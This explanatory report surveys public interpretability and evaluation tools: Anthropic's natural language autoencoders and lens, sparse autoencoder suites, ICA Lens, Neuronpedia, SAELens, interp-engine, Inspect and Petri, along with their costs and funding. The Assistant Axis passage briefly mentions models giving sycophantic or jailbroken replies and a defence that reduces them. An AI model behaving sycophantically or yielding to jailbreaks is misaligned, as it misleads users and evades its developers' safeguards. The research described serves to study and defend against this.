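One objection to both releases is that a developer contributes less than it appears to if its public tools work only on other firms' models, in this case Gemma and Llama, which Google and Meta paid to train. Anthropic's most striking results, including the audit and the 70 per cent success rate for swaps, concern Claude, and outsiders can't check them. When a result fails on an open-weight model, as the split between deliberate and routine tasks did, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is wrong or the model is too small. Anthropic also benefits when outsiders improve the public code, because it uses the same method on its own products.

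The objection is weaker when applied to Anthropic's decision to withhold the Claude versions of its tools. A verbalizer for Claude is a retrained copy of Claude, so publishing its parameters would amount to publishing a Claude model. The lens matrix would reveal much less, but its size would disclose the model's width, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. Neither tool would be of much use without Claude's activations.

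Defenders can also reply that other groups adopt the method rather than the trained components. Nanda wants to build a lens for Gemini, Google's closed model, which requires Anthropic's formula but none of its trained components. JLence rebuilt the lens in a few hundred lines of code from a description. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. Nanda took the idea for TransformerLens with him when he left Anthropic, and Dan Mossing, who led work on OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, co-wrote the NLA paper at Anthropic.

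This reply is convincing for the lens, which needs so little compute that a published formula gives outsiders nearly everything they need, but less so for NLAs. Few university groups could train a pair for Llama 3.3 70B from the paper alone, so the trained components are a large part of what Anthropic gave them. Their release also fits poorly with Olson's argument, which predicts that tools for another company's models will be scarce unless a public body pays. Anthropic may have incurred some of the cost anyway, since the researchers had used Gemma 3 27B in their own experiments while developing the method.

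Neither argument helps someone who wants to examine Claude itself. Anthropic could let outsiders send prompts to a Claude NLA on its own servers, much as NDIF's developers proposed for activations. This would carry the same risk to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic did not include such a service in either release.

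## Sparse autoencoders from universities, start-ups and other companies

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders limited research outside industry. By that October, a group at a Chinese university had published autoencoders for every layer of a model about as large as the bigger of the two models Google had fully covered. The cost is therefore not prohibitive, at least for a well-connected university. Outside groups have found it harder to match a large company's range of models and settings.

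### Bloom's twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 Small

Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) appeared in February, about six months before Gemma Scope. Bloom, who also worked on TransformerLens, trained one autoencoder for the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. Each has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of public web text. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

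One of these autoencoders took about three hours to train. Bloom estimated that an earlier run, with twice as many latents, had taken 20 hours and might cost $10 on a single graphics processor. At that hourly rate, the final twelve would cost about $18, not counting his time or the failed attempts.

Bloom attributed much of the speed to advice that Anthropic had published, including "ghost gradients", an extra training signal meant to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped activating. Soon after he posted the results, a reader found a bug in his version of the technique. Bloom ran more tests and concluded that the autoencoders were still good, partly because using fewer latents had itself reduced the number of dead ones.

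Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme and individual donors paid for this small independent suite. Bloom built it in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind as mentors.

### Llama Scope: 256 autoencoders from a university group

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, covered all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of them worked at Fudan University, some with second posts at the Shanghai Innovation Institute or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In each layer, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the multi-layer perceptron, plus a transcoder for the perceptron. They made each in two widths, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents:

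32 layers × 4 places × 2 widths = 256

The main obstacle was storage. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, so one activation takes up 8,192 bytes. Google DeepMind saved its activations to disk and used 8 billion tokens for most of Gemma Scope. Saving activations for that many tokens at all 128 places in Llama would take about 8.4 petabytes.

He and colleagues generated the activations as they needed them:

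1. The language model reads some text and fills a temporary buffer with activations. A buffer for 500,000 tokens, the size Bloom used, would take up about 4 gigabytes for one place in Llama.
2. The autoencoder trains on activations drawn from the buffer in random order. The order matters because neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, and a batch of near-duplicates teaches the autoencoder little.
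3. When the autoencoder has used half the buffer, the language model refills it and the program shuffles everything again.

This way, one Nvidia A100 processor is enough to train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model. But the activations aren't saved, so the language model has to process the text again to train an autoencoder of the second width. The university's method may therefore use more computing power per autoencoder than Google DeepMind's, but it doesn't need a data centre's disk storage.

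When several processors were available, He and colleagues gave each one a full copy of the language model but only a slice of the autoencoder. Generating activations is slower than training the autoencoder but needs much less memory. One of the wide autoencoders has about 1.07 billion weights (2 × 4,096 × 131,072), and training also requires tracking how each weight is changing.

They also limited the number of training runs by using OpenAI's TopK rule with 50 active latents, so they didn't have to search for a suitable sparsity penalty. After training, they replaced the rule with a fixed threshold that leaves 50 latents active on average, which gives users the flexibility of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design without its more difficult training. During the first tenth of training, they gradually lowered the number of active latents from 4,096 to 50. This kept latents in use from the start and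 made training converge faster, though the final error was the same.

He and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the base model, then checked whether they also worked on its chat version. They found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. At layer 15, the wide residual-stream autoencoder added 0.162 to the base model's loss on ordinary text and 0.090 to the chat model's loss on conversations, though they cautioned that errors may matter less in conversations. On documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times as long as the training texts, the reconstruction error rose by 12 per cent.

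The researchers could not interpret about 10 per cent of the latents in a sample they inspected by hand. They don't report the number of training tokens or the total processor time, so the cost of all 256 runs is unknown, and they name no funder. Many university groups could afford a single A100, but hundreds of runs on one could take a very long time.

### Sharing one autoencoder between layers

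Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, tried to reduce the number of runs instead. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so the researchers, at the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics, trained one autoencoder for each group of similar layers. If A is the cost of generating the activations, T the cost of training one autoencoder, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, then:

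saving = 1 − (A + GT) / (A + LT)

Suppose generating the activations takes 20 units of compute and training each autoencoder takes 10. Including the activations, twelve separate autoencoders would take 140 units and six shared ones would take 80, which is 43 per cent less.

They tested the method on three of EleutherAI's small Pythia models, with up to a billion parameters, and cut the computing power needed for training by up to half. On the smallest model, the shared autoencoders raised the prediction loss by 6.0 per cent. Using the same computing power to train a separate, smaller autoencoder for each layer raised it by 7.4 per cent. But dividing the layers into evenly spaced groups raised it by only 5.4 per cent, so the careful grouping may not always be worth the effort. The team released the code and all the autoencoders.

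Free training software has also made it fairly routine to train single autoencoders. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models begin to reason in steps, using autoencoders that the researchers trained for Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. They used EleutherAI's sparsify library and one of EleutherAI's public datasets, and kept the default settings except for a few choices such as the layers and the number of latents.

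### Suites from companies

Coverage is much more limited for large models. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced support for an autoencoder from Goodfire, a venture-funded start-up. The autoencoder covers only layer 50 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The same announcement lists autoencoders by the researcher Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a set by Arditi and a collaborator, Chen, for seven layers each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

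*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), is the largest suite from outside the three frontier developers. It includes autoencoders for every layer of seven of the company's own Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Multiplying the layers by the versions gives 544 autoencoders with about 37 million latents, compared with more than 30 million in the main release of the first Gemma Scope.

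Alibaba also has its own uses for these autoencoders. In one case, a Qwen model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by strength, found a very active one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer then stayed in English. They later used such latents during further training to make the problem less common. A company that can improve its products this way has a reason to train autoencoders even if outsiders don't use them. Publishing the autoencoders may also attract researchers to Qwen, and the team hopes these researchers will discover new applications.

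Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, and six of its seven models are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills some of these gaps with autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. These cover the attention and perceptron outputs as well as the residual stream, and the researchers trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset. Alibaba and Google DeepMind trained theirs on their own private text, so outsiders can use those autoencoders but can't repeat the training exactly.

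According to Lin and colleagues, Zheng Zhao helped add support for his Meta team's transcoders to circuit-tracer, the attribution-graph library that began in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

### How the coverage compares

Another suite came from a group that wanted to compare training methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders, but for only one middle layer in each of two small models. The main suites compare as follows:

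| Suite | Supplier | Models | Autoencoders | Coverage | Named funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, February 2024 | Individual researcher | GPT-2 Small | 12 | Every layer, residual stream | Manifund and donors, Lightspeed Grants |
| He and colleagues, October 2024 | Fudan University and Shanghai institutes | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | Every layer, four places | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, March 2025 | Mainly independent researchers and Decode Research | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M | Over 200 | One layer per model, residual stream | Open Philanthropy, Lambda |
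| *Qwen-Scope*, May 2026 | Alibaba | Seven Qwen models | 544 | Every layer, residual stream | Alibaba |

Within a single model, Llama Scope comes close to the first Gemma Scope. It covers every layer and the same kinds of locations within each layer, and its training text is public. But Google DeepMind covered two models this way and part of a third, with more widths and several levels of sparsity at each location. This makes Gemma Scope more useful for checking whether a result depends on model size or autoencoder settings.

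Only Alibaba, which has far more resources than a small group, has released a suite on this scale for a whole family of models. A group does not need to be a frontier developer to build a comprehensive suite for a single 8-billion-parameter model. That requirement is closer to true for larger models and whole families, if Alibaba counts as a frontier developer.

### What SAEBench measures

Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to judge whether one sparse autoencoder is better than another. Karvonen and colleagues put together eight measures, including reconstruction quality, how easily a language model can explain the latents, and whether each concept has its own latents.

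One of the new measures is targeted probe perturbation. Suppose three separate linear probes recognise news articles in the categories "world", "sport" and "business". The test sets the 20 latents most associated with "world" to zero and measures each probe's accuracy again. The latents have separated the concept fairly well if the "world" probe loses 30 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, but not if all three lose 30.

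The group compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that those that reconstructed activations better didn't reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, the nested design that Google DeepMind later used in Gemma Scope 2, reconstructed activations slightly worse than several other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. They were also the only design that separated concepts better as the number of latents grew.

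The benchmark results are also encouraging for groups with small budgets. Karvonen and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, whereas Google DeepMind typically used 8 billion. In the cases Karvonen's group tracked, most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens. The group warned that small gains in a score can hide important improvements, particularly in wide autoencoders, so short runs suit experiments better than suites that others will rely on.

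Karvonen and colleagues also ran the tests on Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The comparison is fair for the 2B model because both suites decompose the same activations. Llama Scope's scores would be harder to compare with Gemma Scope's, since they would also depend on how well Llama represents the concepts in the test. Karvonen and colleagues saw this effect with the much smaller Pythia 160M, where Matryoshka autoencoders lost the advantage they had on Gemma at removing an unwanted concept.

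### ICA Lens: directions without an autoencoder

In *ICA Lens* (2026), Sida Liu, an independent researcher, and Feijiang Han of the University of Maryland asked how much researchers could find without training an autoencoder. They used independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from the 1990s that looks for directions along which the data differ most from a bell curve.

The idea is that a meaningful direction should be selective. Along a random direction, a model's activations give roughly a bell curve, with most values near the middle. A direction for "Portugal" should be near zero on almost every token and high on a few. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis, where z is the activation's value along the direction and z̄ is its average:

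κ = mean of (z − z̄)⁴ / [mean of (z − z̄)²]² − 3

A direction whose values follow a bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0, while one with a value of 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Liu and Han found that the latents of public sparse autoencoders also score well above random directions, although they aren't trained to.

To apply the method to one layer, Liu and Han collect a million activations and scale each to the same length. They subtract the average and rescale the data so that it varies equally in every direction. A program then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far as possible from a bell curve, and the resulting axes are the components. Google DeepMind typically used 8,000 times as many activations for a Gemma Scope autoencoder. A million activations from GPT-2 Small take up only about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per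 number.

Earlier researchers had tried independent component analysis (ICA) as a baseline for sparse autoencoders, but the standard software often failed to converge. With the usual settings and a million activations, it converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling the activations beforehand raised this to 8. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95 per cent of its components had converged, which brought the total to 10. For the remaining layers, they looked for fewer components.

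They then sampled 150 components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators could label 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. For example, one component in GPT-2 responds to the word "after", and another to talk about video games. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels on new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This is good evidence that people can interpret the components. It doesn't show that the components are easier to interpret than an autoencoder's latents, because the annotators didn't label any latents the same way.

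Two SAEBench tests compared ICA directly with public autoencoders, using Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-Scope on the Qwen model. When a probe could use only a few components or latents to recognise a concept, ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and consistently beat principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Competitive scores on this test are only modest evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders of different designs, widths and sparsity levels all scored within a narrow range.

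In targeted probe perturbation, ICA did better than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of components. The autoencoders caught up, and sometimes did better, when the test removed more. This is partly because ICA has fewer components to remove. It produces at most 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small, or 1,536 once the test separates positive from negative values, so 500 is about a third of them, compared with about 3 per cent of an autoencoder's 16,000 latents.

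The main weakness of ICA is that it can't find more components than there are numbers in an activation, so it can't represent the thousands of narrow concepts that a wide autoencoder can. Liu and Han recommend using ICA first to help researchers decide where training an autoencoder is worthwhile.

ICA can also help check existing suites. Neuronpedia labelled one Gemma Scope latent "positive affirmations and encouragement", but the closest ICA component seemed to respond to stories about women. Liu and Han measured the latent's strength at 99.5 on "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese". Changing the subject to a man lowered this to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games scored 40.75. All three sentences are about equally positive, so the label was probably wrong or at least incomplete.

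So far, the published tests cover only the residual stream and the token embeddings (the representations a model starts from) in models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer. The *ICA Lens* project page has instructions for fitting one layer of the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. If the method works as well at that size, researchers could examine a new model without waiting for a company to release autoencoders for it.

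## Neuronpedia and SAELens: where the releases are hosted and used

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up the latents of published sparse autoencoders and try them on running models, without writing code or owning a graphics processor. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023. Decode Research, the small organisation that runs the site, also develops SAELens, a Python library for training autoencoders and loading ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia hosts releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, the Fudan group and Joseph Bloom.

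### One latent from upload to use

One of the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has about 262,000 latents for layer 16 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. On Neuronpedia, latent 141,630 has the label "the concept of drift". A latent like this becomes usable in five steps:

1. Neuronpedia runs text through the model and the autoencoder, and records where each latent is active. For this autoencoder, the text was 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, from two collections of chatbot conversations. Each latent gets its own page, called a dashboard, which shows the passages where it is strongest, how often it is active and which output tokens it promotes.
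2. A language model reads this evidence and writes a label. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the one for drift. In 2024, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.
3. Another model can score the label, for instance by trying to predict the latent's strength from it, as in OpenAI's 2023 method. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five more scoring techniques.
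4. A visitor finds the latent by searching for labels with a similar meaning, or by entering a sentence of her own to see which latents respond most strongly. Her own sentence can find a latent even if its label is wrong, as with the one that Liu and Han found under "positive affirmations".
5. She steers the model by turning the latent up or down while it writes a reply.

In its simplest form, steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activation:

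x′ = x + s·d

Here x is the activation, d is the latent's direction and s is the strength she chooses. If d is 0.1 at one position and s is 50, x rises by 5 at that position. A positive s should make the model more likely to write about drift, and a negative s less likely. She can also fix the seed, which controls the model's random choice of words, so that any change in the reply comes from the steering.

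The label is the least reliable part of the page. A label such as "the concept of drift" could refer to boats, genes or racing cars, and a researcher has to read the passages to find out which.

### From a game to a research platform

Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI and data from Neel Nanda's Neuroscope. Lin turned it into a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. The game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

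That was a low bar, since most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. The scores could also become outdated. Lin explained in comments on his Manifund funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, that the game tested each explanation on the passages then known to activate the neuron most, and that the old score stayed even if a stronger passage turned up later. Players couldn't have kept up with the autoencoders that followed. By March 2025, the site had more than 50 million explanations, so 10,000 would have been about 0.02 per cent of them.

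Lin closed the game in early 2024 and, with Bloom's guidance, began building tools for researchers. They uploaded Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, which produced about 295,000 dashboards. In March 2024, Neuronpedia opened an API that let researchers use the site from their own programs.

A year later, Lin released the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million latents and 3 billion recorded activations. According to *Decode*, the organisation's fundraising page, both the code and the data have an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Lin had put most new features on hold for two months to prepare the release. Until then, the site could work with only as many research groups as his engineers had time for, and he hoped that researchers would now write the technical parts themselves. He said the biggest risk was that poor documentation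 and structure could prevent outsiders from using the code.

### Why Google's users load Gemma Scope through SAELens

Researchers load an autoencoder with SAELens by giving the names of the release and the autoencoder. For example, "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small" is an autoencoder for layer 12 with about 16,000 latents, few of them active at once. On its model page for the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind tells users who want to start using the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders right away to load them with SAELens. It also directs users to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of latents appear at different widths.

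Google DeepMind gives no reason on the page, but a shared library has practical advantages. Groups store their autoencoders in different formats and use different rules, such as TopK and JumpReLU, to decide which latents are active. A researcher who loads two suites with separate code may mistake a loading error for a difference between the suites. With a shared library, she can switch suites by changing two names, and Google has one less program to maintain.

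SAELens also trains autoencoders, including Matryoshka ones. David Chanin, its main developer, has added tools for training small autoencoders on synthetic data. Researchers choose the concepts in this data, so they can check whether an autoencoder finds the right ones. They can't check this way on a real language model, because they don't know which concepts are the right ones. The check therefore shows only whether a method works on data as simple as the synthetic data.

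### The developers' releases

Neuronpedia lists 35 releases, ten of which come from the three frontier developers or from participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme:

| Supplier | Releases on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 |
| Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders, Jacobian lens, HeadVis |
| Anthropic Fellows | Circuit Tracer, its transcoders, Assistant Axis |
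| OpenAI | Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, weight-sparse models |

Seven of the ten are among the nine releases the site features at the top of the list. Most of the other 25 come from universities, start-ups and individuals.

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model is keeping to its usual character as a helpful assistant. Since January 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia have been able to compare the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version that limits how far its activations can drift from that character. Chanin and colleagues say the limited version gives fewer harmful, sycophantic or jailbroken replies, though they concede that it can still be broken. Few visitors could run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, but on the site they can test it with their own conversations, which is more informative than reading examples the developers selected.

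On 4 May 2026, Anthropic presented HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026). By 9 June, Neuronpedia was running it for 37 models, with dashboards for more than 36,000 heads (Lin and Chanin, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

The example model is Qwen 3.5 0.8B, which has 24 layers of 8 heads each, or 192 heads in total. To find a head that continues repeated text, a visitor sorts the heads by induction score, which measures how much each head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The visitor then opens a high-scoring head on a passage that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*. When the visitor points at a token in the name, lines show the head attending to the token that came next in an earlier copy.

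Anthropic's own version of the code, *headvis*, is a reference implementation with one recorded change. Anthropic doesn't maintain it or accept contributions. Neuronpedia has made HeadVis a permanent part of its site, lets visitors download the data, and has updated the tool since. Anthropic got credit for a new tool and left its upkeep to others, much as Lerner and Tirole would expect.

OpenAI's older code is also still in use on Neuronpedia. The site's *oai_attention-head* page describes a labelling method that OpenAI wrote for the Transformer Debugger. Using this method, GPT-4o described one latent in a Gemma model as attending to "iPhone" from "Android".

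The site has continued to add tools that build on the developers' work. In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced the J++ lens, which it presents as a better Jacobian lens. On 9 November it returned to neurons, its original subject, adding 8.6 million of them from nine models, 1.3 million community explanations, and support for Liu and Han's ICA Lens. If all the explanations are for the added neurons, they cover at most about 15 per cent of those neurons.

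### interp-engine

Neuronpedia has to read and change activations in more than 20 running models while visitors wait. In January 2026 it was using nnsight for several of these models. On 31 August it released interp-engine, which Decode built to run everything on the site.

interp-engine has 34 standard hook points, whose names are the same for every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4 (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It normally runs on the serving software vLLM. Standard vLLM offers access only to the residual stream, so Decode had to add most of the hook points.

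Lin claims two speed gains for interp-engine over Hugging Face's Transformers library, both on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. He reports more than 40 times the throughput, meaning the amount of text processed in a given time. In a separate demonstration with the Jacobian lens, interp-engine produced the same output about 7 times as fast. The gains may differ because throughput counts many requests at once, which vLLM handles best. If so, a single visitor would notice a gain closer to sevenfold.

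Both figures probably overstate interp-engine's advantage, because they compare it with Transformers, which isn't designed mainly for speed. A comparison with plain vLLM would show how much the hook points slow a model down, and one with nnsight would show whether researchers should switch from it. Decode also ran the tests itself, although it has published results for several other models. The gain is still useful to Neuronpedia, which can now host larger models and allow each user more requests.

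Decode checked the outputs for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines. Lin reports that this uncovered several incorrect outputs in the other engines, which Decode helped to fix. He doesn't name the engines or describe the errors in his announcement, so it is unclear from it whether any published research is affected. Such errors are plausible, since OpenAI's GPT-2 neuron data contained slightly wrong activations.

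Anyone can rerun the checks with Decode's scripts. Agreement between two engines is good evidence that both are correct, but weaker evidence if both use the same faulty description of a model.

### Who pays for Decode Research

Decode Research has no owner seeking to profit from Neuronpedia. The site has no advertisements and there are no plans to make money from it, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2025. Decode's fiscal sponsor is Ashgro Inc., a charity that receives donations on behalf of projects. In its list of grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund names Ashgro as the receiving charity for several other AI safety projects, including AI Safety Camp.

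The most detailed public budget is Lin's request from February 2024, when he had run out of grant money and was paying for Neuronpedia himself. He asked for $250,000 for a year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |

Servers would have taken between 14 and 24 per cent of the total, and most of the rest was the cost of employing Lin, who was working more than 70 hours a week and writing all the code. Lerner and Tirole's account fits the platform's origin better than one might expect for a hosting service, because at first its main expense was one enthusiast's time. The figures are out of date. The site then hosted only GPT-2 Small, which can run without a graphics processor, and the bill must be much higher now that it hosts more than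 20 larger models.

Lin asked for this money but didn't receive it through Manifund, which lists a single grant of $2,500 from 2023. Austin Chen, who made that grant, estimated that the work Lin had already done would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported the project, but Lin didn't say how much it gave.

In 2025, Lin thanked that fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a fund called AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment team. He had applied to the OpenAI team for a grant, but he didn't specify in his thanks whether it gave money as well as data. Neuronpedia also lists Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Manifund as current supporters, without amounts.

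Some of this support looks insecure. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, as EA Funds reported when it launched a new fund with about $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant under Decode's name in its 2025 or 2026 round.

Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, has also given $6,800 as a grant-maker to SAELens and other Decode projects, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page. He suggested that Decode seek money for the computing needed to make 40 million Gemma Scope dashboards, and said he expected to pay for at least part of it. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* shows that Decode had finished about a fifth of them by then and planned to spend the whole grant on computing. Nanda's public list of donations has no entry for that project, so the money may have come another way. Even so, the request shows that Google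 did not automatically fund the hosting of its release.

The dashboard request listed Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin as the team. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, the funder regretted that Tigges, the main member with a research background, was leaving. The funder welcomed Chanin as someone who could fill the gap. Chanin and Lin wrote several of the site's 2026 announcements, but Decode's current staff list is not public.

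### What the host and the developers need from each other

On Neuronpedia, visitors can study Google's latents, Anthropic's lens and a university's autoencoders through one interface. A frontier developer could host its own demos, as OpenAI did for its neuron explanations and its GPT-4 autoencoder. But a company's viewer usually covers one release, and someone has to maintain it after the researchers have moved on, so developers gain a lot from using Neuronpedia.

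Almost six weeks after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, Decode was still uploading dashboards and labels for some of the models and expected to finish in mid-February. The parameters were already available to anyone who could write code, so the delay mainly affected people who needed the website.

Neuronpedia depends more on the developers. Google supplied 18 of the 40 models listed on the site, and OpenAI supplied three. Anthropic supplied none, but many of the site's most prominent tools use its methods, and it helps fund the site. If these companies stopped publishing, Neuronpedia would still have Alibaba's models and work from independent groups, but visitors would have much less to try.

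Decode and individual researchers can fill some gaps. They contributed 11 of the 14 autoencoders that the site added around May and June 2026, including three for Google's Gemma 4. The cloud company Modal donated the computing for two of the others. But each covers only one layer, far less than Gemma Scope 2 offers for Gemma 3.

Neuronpedia relies on Anthropic for both money and material, which could make it reluctant to publish results that embarrass the company. In July 2026, however, it reported that it had failed to reproduce Anthropic's poetry result. This is only limited evidence of the site's independence, because the finding was mild and concerned a much smaller model.

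### If the funding stopped

Much of Neuronpedia would survive if the site shut down. Anyone may copy its code and data, and the data, now more than 5 terabytes, fits on a single large hard drive. A university could put the existing dashboards and labels back online for little money. The autoencoders would also remain available, since suppliers such as Google keep them on Hugging Face.

The live services would stop, including steering, searches with a visitor's own text and attribution graphs for new prompts. Restarting them would require GPUs and someone to maintain the services. Lin designed the site so that others could replace its parts separately, and interp-engine includes a calculator that finds the smallest suitable GPU for a given model. A laboratory interested in one model could therefore run a private copy, but a free public service for 20 models would need a new funder.

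Open code is least useful for replacing the people who add each new release. When Lin published Neuronpedia's code, he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations for a while, because the code was hard for newcomers to extend. Better documentation and AI coding tools may have changed this. SAELens is in a stronger position, because it needs no servers of its own and four community members besides Chanin contributed to it in the weeks before July 2026. If its maintenance stopped, Google's loading instructions would still work for existing suites, but someone would have to add support for new formats.

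## Tools for testing model behaviour: Inspect, Petri and others

Behavioural testing tools give an AI model tasks or staged situations and score what it does. Because they need only the model's output, they also work on closed models such as Claude and GPT-5. The UK government provides Inspect, a framework for writing and running such tests. Anthropic built Petri, an automated auditor, on Inspect. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these tools don't require training a component first. The main expense is the fee each user pays model companies for the answers, so a small group can build a good tool without a data centre.

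### One small evaluation in Inspect

UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. Its introductory example is based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. The evaluation runs as follows:

1. The dataset pairs each question with its correct answer. In one story, Jackson and Chloe are in a hall, and some boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning, and the answer is "bathtub".
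2. Three solvers run in order. The first asks the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has the model criticise and revise that answer.
3. The scorer, which is also a language model, compares the final answer with the one in the dataset. A simple text comparison would work badly, because the model may answer in several sentences.

If the scorer accepted answers to 83 of the dataset's 100 questions, the model would score 0.83. This score depends on the solvers as well as the model. The same model might score lower without the self-criticism step, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same solvers.

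The score also depends on which questions are in the dataset. The question about the boots tests only whether the model followed the story. To test whether the model understands false beliefs, it would have to ask where Jackson, who didn't see Chloe move the boots, will look for them. Inspect logs every run, so a researcher can check what a score is based on.

Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and with open-weight models on the user's own machine. To test another company's model, the user changes the model's name in the command.

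### A framework from a government

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect on 10 May 2024. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), it was the first state-backed body to release an AI safety testing platform for wider use. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called the release an effort to "contribute back" and named three open language models as inspiration: OLMo and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia.

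The government also had its own reasons to fund Inspect. AISI uses it for many of its tests of frontier models, so it would have needed something similar anyway. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said the release cemented Britain's position as the world leader in AI safety. In the public-goods argument, these are private benefits that help explain why a government would pay for a tool that everyone can use.

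Later in 2024, UK AISI counted over 50 contributors, including frontier developers and other countries' safety institutes. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* puts the number at more than 240. The playbook itself is a guide to the rest of the institute's testing system, including safe places to run untrusted code and ways to control spending on model companies' services.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. AISI chose these examples to promote its software, but Apollo's decision to drop its own framework is better evidence of Inspect's value than praise alone would be.

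Inspect is still under active development. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists a release on 26 September 2026, under the permissive MIT licence. JJ Allaire created Inspect while at the institute and has since founded Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit that UK AISI now names as Inspect's joint developer. PyPI lists 15 packages under Allaire's account, including Inspect and two add-ons for Petri. The listing doesn't show who else can publish updates, so it is unclear how much his departure would affect these tools.

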